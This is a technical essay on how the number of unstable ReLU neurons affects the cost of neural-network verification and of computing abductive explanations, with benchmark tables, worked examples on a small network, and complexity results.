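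Xiao and colleagues credit the improvement to weight sparsity, but the ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty also removed many unstable neurons, so its effect could come from sparsity or stability. Setting small weights to zero is a cleaner test of sparsity because it barely changed stability, and it nearly halved the solving time. The next step, ReLU pruning, removed nearly half of the unstable neurons and sped up solving by about the same factor.

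### The speed-up from fewer unstable neurons

The network with all these improvements served as the control. This table shows what changed when Xiao and colleagues added the ReLU-stability loss, with the control's value first in each cell:

| Dataset, ε | Unstable neurons | Solving time (s) | Speed-up | Images proved robust | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278.2 → 101.0 | 6.43 → 0.49 | 13.1 | 91.58% → 94.33% | 98.94% → 98.68% |
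| MNIST, 0.2 | 198.3 → 108.4 | 9.41 → 1.13 | 8.3 | 86.45% → 89.79% | 98.40% → 98.10% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 160.9 → 101.5 | 11.80 → 2.78 | 4.2 | 77.99% → 80.68% | 97.75% → 97.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360.0 → 234.3 | 21.75 → 13.50 | 1.6 | 45.53% → 45.93% | 64.64% → 61.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 665.9 → 54.2 | 82.91 → 22.33 | 3.7 | 7.09% → 20.27% | 50.69% → 40.45% |

Solving became faster in all five settings. On MNIST, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, but on CIFAR-10 it fell by 3.5 points at the smaller radius and 10.2 at the larger. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons.

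The speed-ups cover only the solving step. With the time to build the program included, the average for MNIST at ε = 0.1 fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, a threefold gain instead of a thirteenfold one.

With a larger weight on the loss, a network for the same setting had 16 per cent as many unstable neurons as the control, and solving was 65 times as fast. Test accuracy was 1.00 percentage point lower. The control had 278 unstable neurons, so about 234 disappeared. Each one removed halves the ceiling on the number of cases, so the ceiling fell by a factor of about 10<sup>70</sup>. The 65-fold speed-up is about what removing six neurons would achieve if each one doubled the work.

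The timing method understates the speed-up. About 2.9 per cent of the images reached the time limit on the control network and account for more than half of its average time, so its true average is higher. The solver also takes some time on even a trivial program. But these effects cannot account for a gap of almost 70 orders of magnitude. The verifier settled about 97 per cent of the images on the control network within two minutes, so it never came near the ceiling on case splits.

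### Fewer patterns when few features vary

One reason the ceiling is so loose is that neurons cannot combine their phases freely when the input has few dimensions. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron changes phase on a hyperplane, which is a straight line if only two features vary. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight combinations of phases never occurs. In n dimensions, m hyperplanes create at most

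C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

pieces, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i out of m. The sum equals 2<sup>m</sup> when m is at most n, but it is close to m<sup>n</sup>/n! when m is much larger than n. Since only an unstable neuron's hyperplane passes through the region, m can be the number of unstable neurons and n the number of free features. With 100 unstable neurons in one hidden layer, the limits are:

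| Free features | Patterns at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 5 | 7.9 × 10<sup>7</sup> |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 50 | 6.8 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| 100 or more | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

Deeper networks can exceed these limits. A neuron in a later layer changes phase on a surface that bends wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that random networks do not behave this way on average. For a network with N neurons and n inputs, where N is at least n, the expected number of pieces in a cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

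(TN)<sup>n</sup>/n!.

The constant T depends on how large the neurons' gradients are and how tightly their biases cluster. T stays bounded in wide networks with the usual random starting weights.

Their intuition for the result starts with a single line through the input space. A new piece begins only where a neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. To cross many times, the pre-activation would have to rise and fall repeatedly through the level set by the neuron's bias. With moderate gradients and random biases, each neuron crosses only a few times per unit of length, so the number of pieces along the line grows in proportion to N. In n dimensions, the number of pieces grows like N<sup>n</sup>.

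This bound is useless for inputs the size of an MNIST image. With 1,000 neurons, 784 inputs and T = 1, it exceeds 10<sup>421</sup>, while the trivial bound of 2<sup>1,000</sup> is only about 10<sup>301</sup>. With five inputs, the same formula gives about 8 × 10<sup>12</sup>. A bound of this kind could therefore help with queries that leave few features free, as some explanation queries do, but not with ordinary robustness queries on images.

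The theorem is also about averages over random weights, so a particular network can have many more pieces. It applies only to cubes above a minimum size, which may exclude the small boxes used in robustness queries, and it does not cover convolutional networks, whose neurons share weights. The proof does not guarantee that T stays small during training.

For trained networks, the evidence is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST and counted the pieces along lines through the origin and a training image. The count stayed near 96, the number of neurons, throughout training. They then tried to raise the count by training networks to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. The formula with T = 1 predicts 96<sup>2</sup>/2 = 4,608 pieces, and the networks started with about that many. Memorising more points raised the number only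 by a small constant factor. These counts cover one or two dimensions in small networks, so they support the bound where it is most useful but provide little evidence about high-dimensional regions.

### Listing every piece

When few patterns occur, a program can list them all and check the property on each piece. To list the pieces, Hanin and Rolnick add the network's neurons one at a time, starting from the first layer, and keep a list of the pieces so far. A new neuron cuts a piece in two if its pre-activation is positive at one corner and negative at another. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* instead starts inside one piece and finds the neurons whose inequalities form its borders. Crossing a border switches that neuron's phase and leads to the neighbouring piece, and the method repeats this until it finds no new pieces.

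*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists a network's pieces by crossing the borders between them in parallel, and reports doing so more than 150 times as fast as competing tools. It uses the lists to prove that a dynamical system settles at a resting point. In its small example, a network with two inputs and eight hidden neurons has 16 pieces, out of 256 combinations of phases. Checking each piece separately is simpler than proving the result for the whole region at once, because the network is affine on each piece and only the system's own equations remain nonlinear.

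Listing has to visit every pattern that occurs, whereas branch and bound can rule out a huge number of them with a single bound. Listing is therefore best suited to problems with few inputs, and Hanin and Rolnick note that their method slows down as the dimension rises.

### Neurons that become stable during the search

U counts the unstable neurons at the start of the search, but each split can make more neurons stable. If a verifier detects these neurons near the top of the search tree, it doesn't need to split on them in any branch below.

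Duong and colleagues' verifier, VeriStable, looks for such neurons by selecting up to 64 neurons whose phases are still undecided in a subproblem, preferring those with a bound close to zero. It then uses an external solver to tighten their bounds under the phases assumed so far. If a bound reaches zero, the neuron's phase is fixed for the rest of that branch.

The VeriStable paper built a set of hard problems by combining 38 variants of a fully connected MNIST network with 16 robustness properties, then discarding every problem that α,β-CROWN or another leading verifier, MN-BaB, solved within 200 seconds. Of the 90 problems left, at least one tool solved 51 within 900 seconds. The table gives results on these 51 for different combinations of three additions to a baseline search: stability checks, parallel work on up to 4,000 subproblems, and restarts, which abandon a slow search and begin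 again with a different order of splits.

| Additions to the baseline | Problems solved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 867 |
| Stability checks | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel search and stability checks | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

Stability checks alone solved only two more problems, but combined with parallel search they raised the number solved from 14 to 38. Duong and colleagues explain that the checks make the search tree narrower, so a fixed number of parallel workers covers more of it. Each check fixed few neurons on average, though the number varied widely. Most of the gains came early in the search, so a few stable neurons near the top of the tree can evidently save a lot of work.

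α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the 51 problems and MN-BaB solved 20, but the selection had removed the problems on which these two tools were fastest. On four standard benchmarks, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN each proved 392 properties. The advantage of searching for newly stable neurons thus appeared only on problems that force a verifier to split many times.

Checking for stable neurons after every split takes time as well. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, recomputing all bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. Existing verifiers therefore tend to keep the hidden neurons' first bounds and improve only the bound on the output. The method in *Clip-and-Verify* reuses the linear functions that bound propagation has already computed. If a split assumes that a neuron is inactive, the neuron's linear lower bound cannot be positive on any remaining input,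 which gives a linear inequality on the features. The method can use this inequality in two ways:

- **Relaxed clipping** shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all the inputs satisfying the inequality, then updates every neuron's bounds for the new box.
- **Complete clipping** tightens the bounds of selected neurons over exactly the part of the box that satisfies the inequality.

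For example, if we add a neuron e = x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>3</sub> − 0.3 to the three-neuron network, e ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.5, 0.2). In the branch where c is inactive, x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>3</sub> ≤ 0.25. Relaxed clipping lowers the maximum of x<sub>2</sub> from 0.6 to 0.55 and raises the minimum of x<sub>3</sub> from 0.1 to 0.15. This lowers the upper bound of e to 0.1, so e is still unstable. Complete clipping applies the inequality directly to e, which lowers the upper bound to 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so e is stably inactive and needs no split.

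Complete clipping has to minimise a linear function a·x + c over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε<sub>j</sub>, subject to g·x + h ≤ 0. The minimum equals the largest value, over all β ≥ 0, of

(a + βg)·x̂ − Σ<sub>j</sub> |a<sub>j</sub> + βg<sub>j</sub>| ε<sub>j</sub> + c + βh.

β is the only unknown, however many features there are. The expression is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints where some a<sub>j</sub> + βg<sub>j</sub> is zero, so sorting the breakpoints is enough to find the best β. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one β at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for a standard solver that stopped after ten iterations.

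The largest savings came on benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box instead of neurons. Complete clipping had these effects on α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Subproblems | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million → 5.3 million | 115 → 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million → 1.5 million | 281 → 169 |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million → 2.1 million | 1,581 → 2,846 |

On lsnc, clipping removed 96.3 per cent of the subproblems but reduced the time by only 27 per cent. On nn4sys, it removed half of the subproblems, but the time rose by 80 per cent because each remaining subproblem took longer. Even a sharp fall in the number of subproblems is therefore an unreliable sign of how much work is saved. On the largest control problem, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, taking 29 hours.

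When the verifier splits on neurons, the gains are smaller. With clipping, the standard search proved 351 properties across four image benchmarks, up from 334. On one small CIFAR-10 network, clipping left the share of images proved robust unchanged at 45.5 per cent but reduced the average time from 5.26 to 1.35 seconds.

### What else determines the work

The percentage of stable neurons is a poor guide to solving time when networks differ in size. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the smaller network that Xiao and colleagues trained with their loss has 97.9 per cent stable neurons and took 2.78 seconds to solve. The larger one has 99.5 per cent stable neurons but took 37.45 seconds, because it has 251 unstable neurons and the smaller has 102. In this case, the number of unstable neurons correctly predicts which network takes longer.

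But the number of unstable neurons can also be a poor guide to solving time. The smaller MNIST networks trained with the loss have almost the same number of unstable neurons at all three radii (101.0, 108.4 and 101.5), yet the average solving time rises from 0.49 to 2.78 seconds. At ε = 0.3, a version trained with naive intervals had 179 unstable neurons and took 6.43 seconds, while the control had 161 and took 11.80 seconds. Xiao and colleagues also found that some queries took a long time despite having few unstable neurons, and left the reason as an open question.

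One likely reason is the decision margin, the predicted class's lead at the worst point of the region. A verifier needs no split if the margin is larger than the error of its relaxation. With a suitable lower line, the relaxation of an unstable neuron with bounds l and u is off by at most

u|l| / (u + |l|).

In a network with one hidden layer, the total error is at most the sum of each neuron's error times the absolute value of its output weight. If the true margin exceeds this sum, the first bound proves the property, no matter how many neurons are unstable.

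In the three-neuron network, c is the only unstable neuron within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.5, 0.2). The true minimum of the output in that region is 0.35, and the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.275, which proves the positive prediction without a split. Lowering the output's constant from −0.2 to −0.5 reduces every output, and therefore the margin, by 0.3, but c is still the only unstable neuron in the region. The true minimum is now 0.05, so the prediction still holds, but the relaxation's lower bound is −0.025, so the verifier has to split on c.

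It also matters which neurons are unstable. Under the formula, a neuron with bounds of −1 and 1 has an error of up to 0.5, while one with bounds of −0.01 and 1 has an error of up to about 0.01. With equal output weights, about fifty neurons of the second kind loosen the bound as much as one of the first. A larger radius usually both widens the neurons' ranges and reduces the margin. This would explain the slower proofs at ε = 0.3, though Xiao and colleagues' averages do not separate the two effects.

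The order in which a verifier splits neurons also affects how long verification takes. With restarts, VeriStable solved 48 problems instead of 38, even though the networks and properties were the same and so the same neurons were unstable at the start. *Clip-and-Verify* likewise reserves complete clipping for the neurons scored as most likely to improve the final bound.

Such differences between neurons may also explain why, at ε = 0.3, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for none of the images on the M3 network with 52.5 per cent stable neurons but for 38.9 per cent of them on the one with 53.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues had added the ReLU-stability loss when training the second network, which may have narrowed the ranges of many neurons that stayed unstable. Narrower ranges would tighten the relaxation without changing the percentage of stable neurons.

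## How explanation multiplies the queries and enlarges the region

Computing an abductive explanation takes a series of queries, each about a different region, whereas proving a prediction robust takes one query about one region. The fourth premise, that stable neurons reduce the computation for explanations as they do for robustness proofs, therefore holds only if neurons stay stable throughout the series.

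### The deletion algorithm

Many methods for computing an abductive explanation build on the deletion algorithm, which starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one by one. Ignatiev and colleagues used it to explain neural networks, and Huang and Marques-Silva adapted it to distance-restricted explanations. For an input v, it works as follows:

1. Fix every feature at its value in v. The region contains only v, so the prediction holds.
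2. Choose a feature that has not had its turn, and free it along with the features that are already free.
3. Ask the verifier whether the prediction holds on the whole of the new region.
4. If it does, leave the feature free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, fix the feature again for good.
5. Return to step 2 until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

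An input with n features takes n queries, so an MNIST image takes 784.

One pass is enough to make the result minimal, because freeing more features only adds inputs to the region. Suppose feature i stayed fixed because its query returned a counterexample. Every other feature that was free during that query is also free at the end, so freeing i as well would bring the same counterexample into the region. This holds for every fixed feature, so all of them are needed.

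When an explanation is short, binary search can find it with fewer queries than the deletion algorithm. As Kolárik and colleagues describe it, the method frees a block of features at once and narrows the block until it finds one feature that must stay fixed. If no minimal explanation has more than k of the n features, this takes on the order of k log n queries. For k = 20 and n = 784, that is roughly 200 queries instead of 784. But the first query frees hundreds of features, whereas the deletion algorithm starts by freeing one.

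### Why the result may not be the smallest

The order in which the algorithm tries the features can change the explanation. Take a network with three features between 0 and 1 and the output

y = x<sub>3</sub> + ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1) − 0.5,

which predicts the positive class if y is above 0. On the input (1, 1, 1), y is 1.5. If the algorithm tries x<sub>3</sub> first, y never falls below 0.5, so x<sub>3</sub> stays free. Freeing x<sub>2</sub> as well allows (1, 0, 0), where y is −0.5, and freeing x<sub>1</sub> instead allows (0, 1, 0), with the same result. The explanation is {x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>}.

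In the opposite order, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> can both be free, because x<sub>3</sub> = 1 alone keeps y at 0.5 or more. The explanation is then {x<sub>3</sub>}, which is half the size of the first one, though both are minimal. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) gives another three-feature network in which one minimal explanation has two features and the smallest has one. Its method uses a heuristic to rank the features and tries the least important first, since these are the most likely to stay free. This tends to give shorter explanations but can't guarantee the shortest.

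### What stable neurons would save

Suppose that every neuron is stable on the region where all n features are free. The network is affine there, and so is the margin by which the predicted class beats any rival class j:

margin<sub>j</sub>(x) = M<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> g<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>).

Here M<sub>j</sub> is the margin at v, and g<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which it changes with feature i. If feature i can take any value from L<sub>i</sub> to U<sub>i</sub>, freeing it lowers the margin by at most

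d<sub>ij</sub> = max(g<sub>ij</sub>(v<sub>i</sub> − L<sub>i</sub>), g<sub>ij</sub>(v<sub>i</sub> − U<sub>i</sub>)).

With a perturbation radius of ε on each side, d<sub>ij</sub> is ε|g<sub>ij</sub>|. Because the features move independently, their worst drops add up. A set of free features is safe exactly when its d<sub>ij</sub> sum to less than M<sub>j</sub> for every rival class j.

So the algorithm no longer needs a search. For m classes, it keeps m − 1 running totals and adds one number to each when it frees a feature. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes more generally that a network with no nonlinear activations computes an affine map, so the usual verification questions become linear programs. Over a box, the linear program reduces to the sum above.

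The three-neuron network from earlier sections has no unstable neurons within 0.02 of (0.8, 0.5, 0.2). In this region a and c are active and b is inactive, so the output simplifies to x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> − 0.45. The margin at the input is 0.55. Freeing x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>3</sub> lowers the margin by at most 0.02 each, and freeing x<sub>2</sub> doesn't change it because x<sub>2</sub> cancels. The margin stays positive with all three features free, so the explanation is empty.

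Now suppose that up to U neurons are unstable in any one query. A query can then be split into at most 2<sup>U</sup> combinations of phases. For each combination and each rival class, one linear program finds the lowest margin. The complete explanation therefore needs at most

n(m − 1)2<sup>U</sup>

linear programs. For an MNIST image, n(m − 1) is 784 × 9 = 7,056. If U is 10, the limit is about 7 million linear programs, and if U is 20, it is about 7 billion. Without the 2<sup>U</sup>, the cost would grow only in proportion to the number of features and classes, so U determines whether this route to an explanation is affordable.

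This is an upper bound, and branch and bound often stays far below it, as the previous section showed. Early queries also produce fewer patterns because few features vary. Still, according to *Clip-and-Verify*, the worst-case complexity of any exact verifier that distinguishes phases grows in proportion to 2<sup>U</sup>.

### Freed features make neurons unstable

U must be at least the largest number of unstable neurons in any query. Each feature that stays free enlarges the region for all later queries. Since a neuron that is stable on a region is stable on every part of it, enlarging a region can make stable neurons unstable but cannot make unstable neurons stable. When a query fails, the algorithm returns that feature to its original value, so the region does not grow at that step, but the features freed earlier stay free.

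In the first hidden layer, the loss of stability follows from the range formula. A fixed feature contributes nothing to a neuron's range, so the pre-activation ranges over z(v) ± ε Σ|w<sub>j</sub>|, where j runs over the free features only. Suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of 1 on the input, 784 weights of size 0.05, and a perturbation radius of 0.1. Each free pixel can change the pre-activation by up to 0.005 in either direction, so the neuron is stable with up to 200 free pixels and unstable with more. If the explanation contains 100 pixels, the other 684 must be free together, which is well above that limit.

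Shorter explanations are easier to read, but they have larger regions. An explanation of 700 pixels could come from queries in which nearly all neurons are stable, while one of 20 pixels requires a proof about a region with 764 free dimensions. Bassan and Katz also note that the verifier slows as their algorithm frees more features, because the search space grows.

A verifier could compute bounds once for the region where all features are free. Any neuron certified stable there is stable in every query, so the number of remaining neurons is an upper limit on U, available before the first query. But this limit also counts neurons that are stable only while some features are fixed. To use their stability, the verifier has to compute new bounds as the region changes, which adds work to each of the n queries.

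Timeouts also affect how fast the region grows. Under the usual definition, a feature whose query times out stays fixed, which keeps later regions smaller. De Palma and colleagues propose *verifier-optimal* explanations, which let such a feature vary in later queries and list it separately as "unknown". In their nine-feature tumour classifier, the query for the seventh feature times out. The eighth feature can be free if the seventh stays fixed, but the verifier finds a counterexample for the eighth if the seventh varies. The larger region makes counterexamples easier to find, but a proof has to cover more inputs.

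### A worked explanation

Within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), the three-neuron network has one unstable neuron, c, and the network's output never falls below 0.35. The prediction stays positive throughout, so all three features can be free and the explanation is empty. This explanation is correct, but it tells us only that changes this small can't reverse the prediction, and it doesn't single out any feature.

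To get a more informative answer, let each free feature range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, and try x<sub>3</sub> first, then x<sub>2</sub>, then x<sub>1</sub>:

- **Freeing x<sub>3</sub>.** Neurons b and c are unstable. The lowest output is 0.35, at x<sub>3</sub> = 0, so x<sub>3</sub> stays free.
- **Freeing x<sub>2</sub> too.** Neuron a is always active, and b and c are both unstable. At (0.8, 0, 1), a is 0.3, b is 0.2 and c is negative, so the output is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. The prediction changes, so x<sub>2</sub> goes back to 0.5.
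- **Freeing x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>.** Neuron a now equals x<sub>1</sub>, which is never negative, so a is stably active. Again b and c are unstable. At (0, 0.5, 1), a is 0 and b is 1, so the output is −1.2, and x<sub>1</sub> stays fixed.

The explanation is {x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>}. If x<sub>1</sub> is 0.8 and x<sub>2</sub> is 0.5, the prediction is positive whatever x<sub>3</sub> is. With two unstable neurons in each query, the bound is 3 × 1 × 2<sup>2</sup> = 12 linear programs.

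Trying x<sub>2</sub> before x<sub>3</sub> would give a different explanation, {x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>}. With x<sub>1</sub> at 0.8 and x<sub>3</sub> at 0.2, the output is at least 0.1 for every value of x<sub>2</sub>, so x<sub>2</sub> can be free and x<sub>3</sub> has to stay fixed.

Bassan and Katz have a method that can show whether a smaller explanation is possible. It first looks for features that can each change the prediction alone, which every explanation must contain. It then looks for pairs that can change the prediction together although neither feature can alone. Every explanation must contain at least one feature from each pair. Here x<sub>1</sub> can change the prediction alone, since the output at (0, 0.5, 0.2) is −0.45. x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> form such a pair, since the prediction changes at (0.8, 0, 1). Any explanation therefore needs at least two features, so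 both sets above are as small as possible.

These checks free only one or two features, so their regions stay small and verifiers finish them quickly. In larger networks, the checks may prove fewer features necessary than the deletion algorithm returns. If they prove that five features are necessary and the algorithm returns seven, the explanation is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest one.

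Bassan and Katz also use old counterexamples to avoid searching large regions. Their method holds the free features at their values from an earlier counterexample and varies only the feature under test. In the last query above, this sets x<sub>3</sub> to 1, its value in (0.8, 0, 1), and varies only x<sub>1</sub>. Neurons a and b are then always active and c is always inactive, so the output is 2x<sub>1</sub> − 1.2, which is negative at x<sub>1</sub> = 0. This gives a counterexample without a case split. The restriction can therefore remove every unstable neuron from a query, but it helps only when a counterexample exists, because proving that a feature can stay free still requires searching the full region.

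### Small regions can leave little to explain

The two worked cases show a tension in the argument for stable neurons. Neurons stay stable in a small region, but if the region is too small for the prediction to change, there is nothing to explain.

The same problem arises with networks trained for verification. On the MNIST network that Xiao and colleagues trained for stability at ε = 0.1, their verifier proved robustness for 94.33 per cent of the images. For each of those images, the distance-restricted explanation at that radius is the empty set, which one robustness query finds. Stability helps to answer that query, but robustness verification alone would give the same saving. Stability could make explanation easier beyond that only on the other 5.67 per cent.

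An explanation need not be empty even when every neuron is stable, because the border between two classes can run through a single affine piece. A linear classifier, for example, has no ReLU neurons, but its predictions can depend on several features. Whether explanations become informative before too many neurons become unstable therefore depends on the network.

### Intermediate radii

One reply is to choose a radius between the two extremes. The three-neuron network has such a middle range. The table gives the number of unstable neurons in each query when the algorithm tries x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>1</sub> in that order, with all values kept between 0 and 1:

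| Range of each free feature | Unstable neurons, query by query | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.02 | 0, 0, 0 | empty |
| Within 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 | empty |
| Within 0.35 | 1, 1, 2 | x<sub>1</sub> |
| Within 0.75 | 2, 2, 2 | x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> |
| 0 to 1 | 2, 2, 2 | x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> |

At a radius of 0.35, fixing x<sub>1</sub> at 0.8 keeps the output at 0.25 or more. If x<sub>1</sub> is free, the input can be (0.45, 0.15, 0), where the output is −0.1. This explanation contains only one feature, x<sub>1</sub>, and two of its three queries have only one unstable neuron.

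Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the chosen radius, however. Huang and Marques-Silva say the choice depends on how much coverage or robustness someone wants from the explanation. A set that is sufficient at a large radius is also sufficient at a smaller one, so the smallest explanation cannot shrink as the radius increases. In the example, {x<sub>1</sub>} is sufficient at 0.35 but not at 0.75. Someone who picks a radius to make verification easier may get a short explanation that omits a feature they would have cared about.

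The CIFAR-10 results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that a middle range can exist in trained networks. At ε = 8/255, their network had 54 unstable neurons on average and classified 40.45 per cent of the images correctly, but their verifier proved robustness for only 20.27 per cent. At least a fifth of the images were therefore classified correctly but not proved robust. The verifier may have run out of time on some of them, but those with a real counterexample have a non-empty explanation. Fifty-four unstable neurons allow about 10<sup>16</sup> combinations of phases, which is too many to list but may well be manageable for branch and bound. However, most of this network's predictions are wrong, so its explanations would be of little practical use.

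Queries at a useful radius can also be too hard for the verifier. De Palma and colleagues show a standard MNIST explanation at ε = 0.25 for a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons. It covers so much of the image that they call it too large to be meaningful. Timeouts can enlarge an explanation this way, because every undecided pixel stays fixed as part of it.

### Excluding unrealistic inputs

Another response is to keep the full range of each feature but exclude inputs that never occur. A counterexample unlike any real input is a poor reason to include a feature in the explanation, and excluding such inputs may also stabilise some neurons. Kolárik and colleagues allow for this by defining a *constrained adversarial example* as an input that changes the prediction and satisfies a stated condition. Their survey assumes that every feature has a finite range, on the grounds that networks behave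 unpredictably far outside the range of their training data.

Suppose that x<sub>3</sub> never exceeds x<sub>1</sub> in real inputs to the three-neuron network. Neuron b has the pre-activation x<sub>3</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>, so it is stably inactive on all such inputs. With each free feature otherwise ranging from 0 to 1, the algorithm now proceeds as follows:

- **Freeing x<sub>3</sub>.** The condition limits x<sub>3</sub> to at most 0.8. Only c is unstable, and the lowest output is 0.35.
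- **Freeing x<sub>2</sub> too.** Only c is unstable. The counterexample (0.8, 0, 1) violates the condition and no longer counts. The lowest output is 0.1, so x<sub>2</sub> stays free.
- **Freeing x<sub>1</sub> too.** Now a and c are unstable. The input (0, 0, 0) satisfies the condition and has an output of −0.2, so x<sub>1</sub> stays fixed.

The explanation shrinks from two features to one, and two of the three queries have one fewer unstable neuron. A realistic condition can thus shorten an explanation and reduce the computation needed to prove it. The deletion algorithm still returns a minimal set, because freeing a feature enlarges the region even when a fixed condition limits it.

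This condition stabilises b because it coincides with the border at which b changes phase. A condition that cuts through the region elsewhere might not stabilise any neuron. To prove that b is stable, the verifier must also use the condition when computing bounds. When x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> are both free, each can still take any value from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives b a range of −1 to 1 and fails to certify that it is stable. Complete clipping, described in the previous section, applies the inequality directly and proves that b is inactive.

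The harder problem is finding a condition that holds for every input that occurs. In a table of loan applications, one can require that years in employment never exceed age. Realistic images are much harder to describe, as Serra and colleagues' pixel-sum condition illustrates. If the condition excludes inputs that do occur, the explanation does not cover them. In the example, fixing x<sub>1</sub> guarantees nothing about an input where x<sub>3</sub> exceeds x<sub>1</sub>.

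### How hard explanation is in theory

Both replies try to make U small on regions that matter. Complexity theory can test whether a small U would be enough. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared several kinds of model whose features are all 0 or 1. They call a sufficient set of features a *sufficient reason*. A perceptron in their comparison is a linear classifier with no hidden layer, and a decision diagram is a generalised decision tree:

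| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |

A "no" answer to a coNP-complete problem has a proof that is quick to check, here a counterexample, but no known algorithm always decides such a problem quickly. Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete problems are believed to be harder still. A program has to find a small set and rule out every counterexample to it, so it would still face a hard search even if it could solve each NP problem in one step.

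ReLU networks are hard to explain because they can simulate logic circuits. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, and ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1) computes AND. The NOT neuron is stable because 1 − x is never negative, but the AND neuron is unstable if both inputs can vary freely. Networks that encode hard circuits must contain many unstable neurons, because otherwise the bound in U would make their sufficient reasons easy to check.

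The perceptron corresponds to the case where all neurons are stable and there are two classes. There is one margin, and freeing a feature reduces it by a fixed amount. Freeing the features with the smallest reductions first frees as many as the margin allows, which leaves the smallest explanation. This matches the method of Barceló and colleagues, who check whether the k most important features are sufficient.

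A single unstable neuron can make this method fail. If the output is p − ReLU(q), where p and q are linear in the features, it equals the smaller of p and p − q, so the free features have to stay within two margins at once. Freeing a feature may reduce one margin only slightly but the other by a lot. The same difficulty arises with three classes and no unstable neurons, because the predicted class must outscore two others.

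Choosing as many features as possible within two budgets is NP-hard. Suppose 2k positive numbers add up to 2T. Deciding whether k of them add up to exactly T is a standard NP-hard problem. Let feature i use a<sub>i</sub> of a first budget of T, and C − a<sub>i</sub> of a second budget of kC − T, where C is larger than 2T. No more than k features fit the second budget. If k features fit both, the first budget means their numbers add up to at most T, and the second means they add up to at least T, so they add up to exactly T. Finding the smallest explanation would therefore determine whether k of the numbers add up to T.

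A small U therefore makes minimal explanations tractable, but not the smallest ones. Finding the smallest ones is hard only when the numbers involved have many digits. If the weights are coarsely rounded, a table of partial sums solves the two-budget problem quickly. For networks in general, Ignatiev and colleagues compute a smallest explanation by repeatedly proposing a smallest set that agrees with all counterexamples so far and adding a new counterexample whenever the set fails. Checking each set takes one verification query, but the number of sets to check can grow exponentially.

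### Complexity by parameter

Parameterized complexity studies when a hard problem becomes manageable because some quantity k is small. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size n, where f depends only on k. Even if f grows exponentially, large inputs remain feasible as long as k is small. A running time such as n<sup>k</sup> becomes impractical much sooner.

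Barceló and colleagues applied this approach to the different question of whether changing at most k features can alter the prediction, with k as the parameter. For networks whose weights have few digits, they proved under standard assumptions that the question is harder when the network is much deeper. They did not parameterize their results on sufficient reasons, but they recommend looking for parameters that better reflect how hard a model is to explain in practice.

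Later work chose other parameters or other objects to explain:

- Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, studied minimal and smallest abductive explanations. Their parameters include the size of the explanation and the number of rules in the model, but they covered decision trees, rule-based models and ensembles of these, not neural networks.
- Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied parameterized complexity to neural networks. They studied the search for a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour, whereas an abductive explanation selects input features.
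- *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) takes the number of input features as its parameter. For an explanation query, the corresponding number is that of the free features, which is small only at the start of the deletion algorithm.
- *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that certain global explanations, which concern a model's behaviour over a whole domain, can be efficient to compute even though explanations of single predictions remain hard. For neural networks, it obtains efficient results by taking the probabilities from a fixed dataset, so the guarantee concerns that dataset and not every point in a continuous region.
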